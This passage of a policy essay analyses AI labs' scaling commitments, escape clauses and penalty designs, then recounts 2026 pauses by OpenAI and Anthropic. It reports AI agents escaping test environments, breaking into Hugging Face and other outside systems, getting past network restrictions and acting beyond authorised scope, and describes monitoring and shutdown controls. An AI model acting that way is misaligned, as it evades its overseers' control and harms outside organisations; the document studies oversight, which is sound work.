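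### Rules written before anyone could measure the danger

In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping". He warned that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and that risks nobody had yet noticed might matter more than the ones companies had written rules for. A lab facing this uncertainty has a reason to wait before binding itself. It can adopt a strict rule later, when it knows more, but a strict rule adopted too early is hard to undo.

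Karnofsky later worked on the policy at Anthropic, and his account of the ASL-3 safeguards suggests how a badly aimed rule might do harm. The security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on the theft of model weights, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He is also unsure whether it was better to make the models very hard to misuse on a few topics than somewhat harder to misuse on many. And if staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may follow its wording without serving its purpose.

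A precise rule can also measure the wrong thing. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, lets the company release a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also requires the model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the results could check both numbers, but xAI could meet the second requirement and still release a model that lied 49 percent of the time on the test.

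Karnofsky's account also contains good evidence for firm requirements. He believes Anthropic made its models more resistant to jailbreaks than it would have done without something very like the policy. The work needed help from busy people across the company, who had their own priorities and ideas about what was dangerous. They had to build the classifiers into the products, handle complaints from customers whose legitimate questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get other platforms that sold the models to run the classifiers too. A published requirement with the leadership's support made this a shared goal. This is an insider's judgement, and nobody can check it against an Anthropic that had no policy, but the mechanism is plausible.

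The much harder ASL-4 safeguards did not create the same urgency. According to Karnofsky, staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. That is sensible management advice, but it doesn't establish how much safety is enough, because the danger may require much more than a lab can achieve on schedule.

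Uncertainty about tests and safeguards is therefore a good reason to revise them as evidence comes in, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement to wait. A hospital that finds a flaw in its test for an infectious disease should improve the test and keep isolating infected patients. A lab that puts off committing until it knows more may end up deciding when a powerful model is almost ready and a delay would hurt it most.

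### When a test result is too expensive

Karnofsky also argues that drastic consequences distort the judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own if a model reached one of the higher levels. Karnofsky thought this would be extremely damaging to Anthropic and do the public little good. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

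This testimony deserves some weight because, although it helped Karnofsky's case for the new policy, he also had to admit that commercial consequences were affecting his employer's risk assessments. Nine months after Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had neither compelling evidence that the risk of helping novices make weapons was high nor a good enough case that the risk was low. When evidence is this ambiguous, a large penalty for one reading may influence which reading careful people choose.

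Removing the penalty makes it easier to be honest about the test, but the commercial pressure shifts to the decision to release. Executives can go ahead whatever the result, but they still have to judge whether the benefits justify the risk, with billions of dollars at stake. Outsiders get a more accurate report, but companies are less restrained. That could be a good exchange if governments acted on the reports. But GovAI expects less of a reaction when a company reports that the risk is unacceptable and still defends the release than when it breaks a promise to pause.

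A fixed threshold also gives outsiders a moment to ask questions. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on published risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single event causes alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which criticizes the change.

A company could reduce the distortion and keep the consequence by letting people who would not lose anything from a delay interpret the tests. It could also divide the consequence into steps, as Schelling recommended for promises in general. An early warning might require a month of extra testing, stronger evidence might restrict the release to a few customers, and only a clear result would stop training. Staff would have less reason to bias each judgement because less would depend on it. But smaller steps could also let the company abandon its commitment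 gradually.

### Would stopping alone make the world safer?

The strongest objection to fixed thresholds is that a careful lab that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. Suppose that all other developers together create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that one careful lab's new model would add 2 percentage points. If the lab goes ahead, the total risk is 12 percent. If it stops training and releasing models, its absence raises the risk from its rivals by x points, so the total is 10 + x percent. Stopping therefore reduces the total risk only if x is below 2.

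| x | Total risk if the lab stops | Compared with going ahead (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 3 points safer |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 1.5 points safer |
| 2 | 12% | No difference |
| 4 | 14% | 2 points more dangerous |

There are good reasons to think x could be large. Rivals might gain the lab's customers, researchers and investors. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in today's political climate, it would look deluded, and some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also argues that the leader in a race is best placed to propose a draw, so a lab that falls behind may lose influence over other labs' safety.

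When a lab delays a release, x depends partly on how many customers switch to a rival and how dangerous the rival's product is in their hands. Suppose the lab's 2 points come entirely from customers who misuse its model. If half of them switch to a rival whose product is twice as dangerous in their hands, x is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the delay does not reduce the total risk. If only a quarter switch, x is 1 and the delay removes one point of risk. This calculation leaves out any effect on how fast rivals develop their next models.

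But x could be negative. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it might have prompted collective action. Rivals may also slow down a little when they have less competition, as they do in Gan's model of the race.

Nobody has measured x, which probably depends on the lab's lead, the length of the pause and the politics at the time. The 2 points are also a guess. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone could be right in some future circumstances, and he has written a private document about them, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough to make a commitment. This is a strong argument against promising to pause in every case, but a much weaker one for going ahead in any particular case, because the lab would not know x then either.

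That uncertainty also makes it easy for self-interest to bias the estimate of x. If a lab would lose billions of dollars by waiting, its executives have a strong motive to estimate x at 2.5 rather than 1.5, and no outsider could prove them wrong. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan defended the new policy by saying that it made no sense to stop when others were going ahead and Anthropic was adding no risk. In the arithmetic above, this assumes that x is at least 2, which is the point in dispute. Mowshowitz worries that pointing to worse companies will become a "basically universal excuse" whenever stopping would be expensive.

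Every lab can use the others as an excuse not to stop. Suppose three labs each add 2 points of risk, for a total of 6. If one stopped, its 2 points would disappear, but the risk from the other two would rise from 4 points to 6.5. Each lab could correctly say that stopping alone would raise the total by half a point. Yet if all three stopped, all 6 points would disappear. Karnofsky says the real situation is not a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, because he thinks some companies would carry on whatever the others did. If he is right, voluntary restraint cannot remove all the risk, though it might still remove some.

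Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, objected that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". If a lab can drop the promise because of competition, outsiders can't rely on it in the situation that worried them most.

This does not mean that a lab should stop when stopping would do harm. Mowshowitz writes that practically none of Anthropic's critics wanted it to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka, one of the harshest, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company to answer for having made the promise. The two sides agree that a lab may sometimes have to depart from its threshold, but disagree about who should decide and what consequences the lab should face.

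### A rule with a price for breaking it

Economists have had a similar argument about central banks. A government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to allow more of it to boost employment. A rigid rule removes the temptation, but it also prevents the bank from responding to an unusual crisis.

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed that a government appoint a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but keep the right to overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. In normal times, overruling the banker is not worth the penalty, so inflation stays low. In an extreme crisis it would be, so the banker relaxes the policy just enough to avoid being overruled. In her model, this arrangement works better than either a banker whom nobody can overrule or a government that decides freely each time. Some countries have rules of this kind. For example,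 the British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances.

A simplified example shows how this could apply to a lab. Suppose the lab's models reach a threshold ten times. Nine of those times, waiting is best for society, and going ahead does 10 units of harm. The tenth time, the rule is mistaken, and waiting does 60 units of harm. The lab would gain 20 by going ahead each of the nine times and 70 the tenth time. It waits only if the penalty for going ahead is greater than its gain.

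| Arrangement | What the lab does | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Always goes ahead | 90 |
| Penalty of 100 | Always waits | 60 |
| Penalty of 40 | Waits nine times and goes ahead once | 0 |

The last figure assumes that the lab pays the penalty to the public. Even if the 40 were wasted instead, the lab would do less harm than under either of the other arrangements.

The moderate penalty works because the lab has most to gain from going ahead when the rule is mistaken. Competition can stop this from working, because a close race raises the lab's gain from going ahead whether the rule is right or wrong. Suppose that on some of the nine ordinary occasions a rival is so close that the lab would again gain 70. The lab would accept the penalty and go ahead on those occasions too. If this happened six times, the harm would be 60, the same as under the rigid rule. If it happened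 seven times, the harm would be 70, and the rigid rule would be better.

Lohmann's result also assumes that the government can choose the cost of an override precisely and cannot reduce it when a crisis comes. A lab's threshold may look like a rule that is costly to override, but a lab that can amend its own framework can lower that cost when a crisis comes.

Safety advisers at AI labs may give way in advance, as the banker does. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and may face few consequences if nobody outside hears about it. Advisers who expect to be overruled could therefore soften their recommendations, even in ordinary cases. Outsiders would then see advisers and executives agree, but could not tell whether the safeguards were good or the advisers had given up.

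Work on central banks also helps show where flexibility is most useful. If the public knows as much about the economy as the bank does, the bank gains nothing from discretion, because society could have written the best response into a rule. Discretion is valuable when the person who decides has knowledge that others lack. A lab knows far more than outsiders about its own model and whether its safeguards work, but it knows its rivals' unreleased models and security much less well. Labs therefore have a better claim to discretion over their own tests than over whether competition justifies going ahead.

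### Escape clauses outside Anthropic

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which explained the original scheme, already suggested an escape clause. A developer could sometimes keep scaling up its models if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk, and if it had exhausted the other ways of preventing this, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

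Having to make this confession would discourage companies from using the clause. If an executive told a government that the company's own models created an immediate risk of catastrophe, the company might face an investigation, resignations or a shutdown. A company would probably not risk that to launch a few weeks earlier. But METR's wording does not mention telling the public, and the developer decides whether it has exhausted the alternatives.

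Karnofsky later thought this language depended too much on there being a clear moment when the risk became unacceptable, early enough to prevent disaster but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now expects labs to spend a long time unable either to show that their models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. If a lab invoked the clause then, he fears that nobody would react, and that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. This is a real weakness in METR's wording, but a lab could instead admit that it could no longer show its model was safe, which would be a more modest claim, true and still embarrassing.

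In April 2025, OpenAI added a different clause, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

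Two of these conditions are useful. Because the clause depends on a rival's release rather than its secret plans, outsiders can at least check that the release has happened. The clause also requires public acknowledgement, so OpenAI cannot use it secretly without breaking its terms. But OpenAI decides whether the other system is high-risk and whether the safeguards are comparable. It also has to judge the effect on overall risk, which requires much the same kind of estimate as a lab makes when working out x.

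The promise to remain "more protective" may also be weak. It most naturally means that OpenAI's safeguards must be better than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 30 percent and still keep the promise. The condition on overall risk might rule out such a large reduction, but only if OpenAI concluded that the extra harm was meaningful.

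Google DeepMind's framework makes other companies' practice part of its ordinary standard. Version 3.0, as METR quotes it, allows further development or deployment of a model that has reached a misuse threshold if, for example, the safeguards have reduced the risk appropriately and the weights have the recommended level of security. The company can instead decide that a different level of security is adequate, for instance because it matches the security of "other models with similar capabilities". This makes some sense because protecting one model achieves less if thieves can easily steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if the whole industry protects its weights badly, the company could meet this standard with equally poor security.

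| | METR's suggestion | OpenAI's clause | Google DeepMind's wording on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen first | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and other ways of preventing it have failed | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The company judges its security adequate |
| Whom the lab must tell | Employees, the board and state authorities | The public | Nobody, under this wording |
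| What still limits the lab | Continued testing, and work toward limits on all developers | Safeguards that are still "more protective", and no meaningful rise in overall risk | Security that matches similar models, or another reason to call it adequate |

METR's suggestion comes closest to Lohmann's arrangement, because using it would have serious consequences for a lab. OpenAI would face a milder consequence, bad publicity. Google DeepMind would face almost none, because outsiders couldn't distinguish its use of the wording from ordinary compliance. Google DeepMind does separately say that it aims to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

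### Who may change the rule, and when

An escape clause restrains a company only if the company has no easier way out of its commitments. An unlimited power to amend the document is an easier way out, so it weakens every promise in the document, including the conditions of the escape clause.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not in practice revise its policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the February change a year earlier, and it took a great deal of effort. The effort required was a real obstacle, but outsiders could not see it at the time, and a company in a hurry might overcome it sooner. Karnofsky would also like future revisions to be somewhat easier.

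A better arrangement would let a company correct its mistakes but require notice and reasons. In its 2023 guidance, METR asked developers not to make changes in a "rushed or opaque way". Several companies have written rules about updates, with very different effects. Magic, a small AI developer, has said in advance what kind of evidence would justify loosening its rule. It can raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread without significant catastrophic risk, but its board must approve the change, with advice from outside experts. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises to make its framework stricter when a model reaches a threshold, by defining a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards.

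Meta's rule is more worrying. If a model appears to make one of its catastrophic scenarios possible, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If they would, Meta adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. Meta might be right about the barriers, since instructions for a weapon are less dangerous if nobody can get the materials. But it would be rewriting its framework while development of a valuable model was paused, which is when its judgement would be least reliable.

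Kydland and Prescott suggested avoiding this problem in economic policy by having the legislature pass rules that take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. Two years would be too long for AI, but a lab could promise that any loosening of its framework would take effect after six months and would not apply to models already in training. It could still tighten its rules immediately. The delay would sometimes keep a bad rule in place for six months, so the lab would also need an escape clause, with a penalty for using it, for cases that could not wait.

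Making promises harder to escape can also make them weaker. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argued that the harm policymakers would suffer from going back on a strong commitment is a key reason they avoid making one. AI companies may react in the same way. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. Critics who punish every revision equally may therefore get weaker promises next time. They would do better to accept corrections that come with notice and evidence, and to reserve their criticism for changes that free a company from a rule just as it starts to bind. But a lab can also amend a notice period written into its own framework, unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

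## What did labs do in 2026 when stopping became expensive?

When models reached the first thresholds in 2025, the labs added safeguards and still launched their products. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted training runs, tests and releases, and both said they lost revenue or part of their lead as a result. Nearly all public information about these decisions, including the reasons and the losses, comes from the companies.

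### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, and at the same time stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited both events as reasons for a wider slowdown.

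OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. During the pause, the company hardened its research environments, attacked them to find gaps, and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

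OpenAI also began using more computing power to monitor its models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. They add roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so a fixed supply of chips can do about 17 percent less monitored training. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, and has applied it since 7 August whenever Astra uses tools. Unmonitored work needs no extra computing power, so the increase across all of OpenAI's work is less than 20 percent.

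The figure comes from OpenAI itself, but it is the most precise cost either company reported in 2026. Unlike a pause, which is temporary, the monitoring will impose this cost for as long as OpenAI continues it.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake can weaken capability thresholds, because a company that underestimates a model will also be slow to conclude that the model has crossed one.

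### What the Critical threshold required of Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Given suitable tools, the model could find and attack new flaws in well-defended systems largely on its own. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

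This was the first test of OpenAI's most demanding promise.

| What OpenAI's 2025 framework provided for at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and paused some training, while other work continued |
| Safeguards that the company's leaders judge adequate before release | Trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, isolated it more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, monitored its use of tools, and kept its strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers |
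| A new version of the framework, which OpenAI expected to write before it had a Critical model | Announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra |

The safeguards in the table come from Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical ability, OpenAI kept the promise only in part, because it let some work on Astra continue. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI could say that it had already specified the safeguards. On either reading, OpenAI itself decided when the halt could end. The release came 27 days after the first warning, so the promise allowed a short, partial halt even though it had seemed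 to require a long one.

The 2023 framework would have been harder to satisfy, because safeguards would have had to lower Astra's score by two grades, from critical to medium, before release. Astra might have met that requirement too.

The threshold probably still had some effect. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber functions would prevent some agencies and businesses, which it would like to have as customers, from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses. It also said it was applying the same principle as in 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, which was a good reason to restrict its next model anyway. OpenAI gave both reasons together, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have restricted Astra because of the threshold alone.

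### Rewriting the framework at the moment it applied

OpenAI said that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. There is a good argument for this, because the framework was mainly a guide to which models were safe to release, and release rules would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The timing is still awkward, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave. A company should write the rule for a Critical model before it has such a model, because once it has the model, it also has a product to launch. OpenAI began rewriting its rules when the strictest was about to apply, and it released the model before it finished the rewrite.

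The new rules may be stricter in some respects. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a requirement would apply even if nobody had noticed the model crossing a threshold. A full safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and other dangerous industries already use them. But OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", called its guidelines initial, and was still working on a framework that would turn them into rules. If the new framework removes or softens the halt at Critical, OpenAI will have weakened its strongest promise soon after the only occasion on which it applied.

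A second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. It is built to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI offered it at first to a small group of vetted customers, the broadcaster CNA reported. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders want the model because it can find such flaws, and OpenAI would not sell it to everyone because it can also exploit them. The company planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. In practice, a Critical rating has led OpenAI to control access more than to stop.

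### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). This pause was slightly shorter than the one in August but much broader. It also covered running these models with tools, according to OpenAI's statement at the time, quoted by the Press Trust of India.

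No threshold required OpenAI to stop, but it did so after finding that its containment did not work, and it waited until it had better protection. It has since cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Faster controls could make the next halt less disruptive, because the company could stop one piece of work immediately and might not need to shut down everything else while it investigates.

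OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI later described this decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is a better example of restraint than the release of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI withheld a product it had planned to sell. Withholding it was also in OpenAI's commercial interest, since few businesses want an agent that does things they have not authorised.

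### What Anthropic held back before November

Anthropic's longest delay of 2026 began in February. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company had its first Mythos-class models then but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Replying to a critic on 21 October, Amodei listed this delay first among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

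Anthropic delayed these models because its leaders thought they were dangerous in a way its capability thresholds did not cover. The policy it adopted that February covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no threshold for hacking.

Amodei's list also included Anthropic's strict biology filters. He said that biologists joke about them and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. These filters do stem from a threshold, since Anthropic added the first of them when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Losing customers to a less restrictive rival costs the company money every month, and outsiders could check this by asking the customers.

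Over the summer, Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's September halt, these pauses were responses to a containment failure.

Anthropic also kept a promise to limit how its models are used, even at the risk of losing government business. In February, the same month it withdrew its general promise to pause, it refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. It would not give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

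These limits concern how a customer may use a model, so nobody had to measure what the model could do. Anthropic also could not give way quietly, because the Pentagon knew exactly what it had asked for. In terms of the keeping condition, outsiders were almost certain to notice a breach, and employees and customers who cared about the limits would have seen it as a surrender. Capability thresholds rarely have either advantage. But refusing the Pentagon did not require Anthropic to slow its research, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would accept falling behind its competitors.

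### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced several further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The steps restrict different things, though news reports sometimes treated them as one.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to protect the new model's weights from theft. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its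 progress by January.

Anthropic's pretraining delay does not affect the models it already sells, and smaller research projects continue (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive model weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Business Today, 2026, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*).

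Separately, Anthropic put off general releases until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Scripps News, in a report from CNN, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today wrote that it had put off only some of them. Scripps News also reported that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, which fits better with Business Today's narrower account.

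The third measure is a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

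The research time Anthropic loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up its researchers. If it made them 20 percent faster than the old one does, they could do 14 days' work in under 12, so they would lose a little over two days. If it doubled their speed, they would lose seven. The rule therefore slows research only slightly now but will slow it substantially as AI takes over more of the work, which is also when Anthropic would have the strongest reason to drop the rule.

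The waiting period has a fixed length and applies to future models, unlike the delay. It is closer to an if-then commitment than anything else Anthropic announced that day, although the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

### Thresholds, incidents and free choices

| Decision | Main cause | Reason for placing it there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos-class models from general release, February to June | Chosen freely | Its thresholds did not cover hacking |
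| Anthropic pauses some evaluations and training environments, summer | Incident | Its models had broken into outside systems |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run, August | Incident and threshold | OpenAI cited both |
| OpenAI makes costly monitoring compulsory, August | Mainly incident | It had not monitored the model that escaped |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September | Mainly threshold | A Critical model needed adequate safeguards |
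| OpenAI halts training and evaluation for 11 days, September | Incident | A model had got past its network restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Chosen after internal tests | No published pass mark decided the matter |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, November | Mainly threshold | It needed safeguards, though OpenAI chose the form |
| Anthropic delays pretraining for at least six weeks, November | Chosen freely | It raised its own standard and said there had been no incident |
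| Anthropic puts off general releases, November | Chosen freely | It judged its misuse detection too weak |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November | Chosen freely | It offered the wait as an experiment |

Some of these labels are uncertain. "Chosen freely" means only that no published rule required the decision and that the company cited no incident as the reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the November essay, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

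The evidence on other companies is much thinner. Google and Meta have also reported since July that models in testing did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Google seems to have kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Google was releasing models quickly while Anthropic was holding back, but this does not show that Google sped up in response.

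### How much did the delays really cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half of its lead.

The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the security work would have been necessary before the new model's release anyway. If that work would otherwise have held up the finished model for four weeks in 2027, doing it now turns a six-week delay into a net delay of two weeks. Rivals also lost time, which reduces the damage to Anthropic's position. OpenAI's pauses in August and September totaled 25 days, although they covered different work.

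One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to use its computing power for the later stages of training. The pause would then have been part of its normal cycle. Another reader thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. The company could answer the question by showing an outsider its original schedule and how it used its chips in November and December.

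Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, adding roughly $90 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion. The price should have fallen if shareholders had expected the delay to lose Anthropic its lead, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of what a delay will cost. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which the company has not confirmed, and some investors may have bought shares because they thought the next model would be very powerful.

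The Mythos delay looks more expensive, because Anthropic kept models it had already built from most customers for four months. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A Chinese rival therefore took about eight months to come close on that ability, and Anthropic held its models back for half of that time. The delay also seems to have given defenders several months to use the model before anything similar was widely available. To estimate how much the delay cost Anthropic, an outsider would need to know how much demand there was and whether the company had enough computing power to meet it.

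OpenAI's account of its sacrifice has the same weakness. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman presented the September pause as having hurt the company competitively. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that, by their account, OpenAI had chosen to pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Eleven days without training or evaluating the best models must have set the company back somewhat. But Altman and Brockman were also arguing for shared standards because careful companies need protection from careless ones, so OpenAI had a reason to make the harm sound large. Amodei had the same reason in his essay, published a few hours earlier.

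### Other reasons to stop

A lab whose agents have broken into another company may face lawsuits. Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that changed nothing after one escape would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent the next. The wish to avoid lawsuits would explain OpenAI's September halt well, but it would explain Anthropic's six-week delay less well because Anthropic said there had been no incident.

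Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies, including several prominent safety researchers who had broken with the company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, a few days after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The day after joining OpenAI's nonprofit board in September, Paul Christiano said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

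Politics may also have mattered. The balance of power in Washington was about to change, and Lotz reported growing calls to restrict AI development. A company trying to influence a new law has more authority if it already follows part of its own proposal, and Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps toward the law he wanted.

Amodei's own theory also implies that the sacrifices are smaller than they look. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond to such practices too. If so, a delay for safety helps the company recruit and sell, which offsets some of what it loses by waiting. A pause to please investors or avoid a lawsuit protects the public just as well while it lasts. But the company will have less reason to pause when investors want speed or the critics have moved on, so its motives help predict what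 it will do next.

### What moved the labs

In 2026, published thresholds affected the conditions of a release more than whether it happened. They did not cause the year's longest or broadest stops. Anthropic's long delays went beyond what its rules required, and OpenAI's broadest stop followed a security failure. When a model did reach OpenAI's strictest threshold, the company restricted some of the model's functions and released it within a month.

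This does not show that labs can rely on judgement instead. Anthropic's delay is evidence in favour of judgement, since the company held back a major training run nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so, and neither of its two remaining promises to delay seems to have required it. But the public hears mostly about decisions to stop, because companies seldom announce decisions to carry on. OpenAI's decision not to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face was also a judgement, and the public heard of it only because of the break-in.

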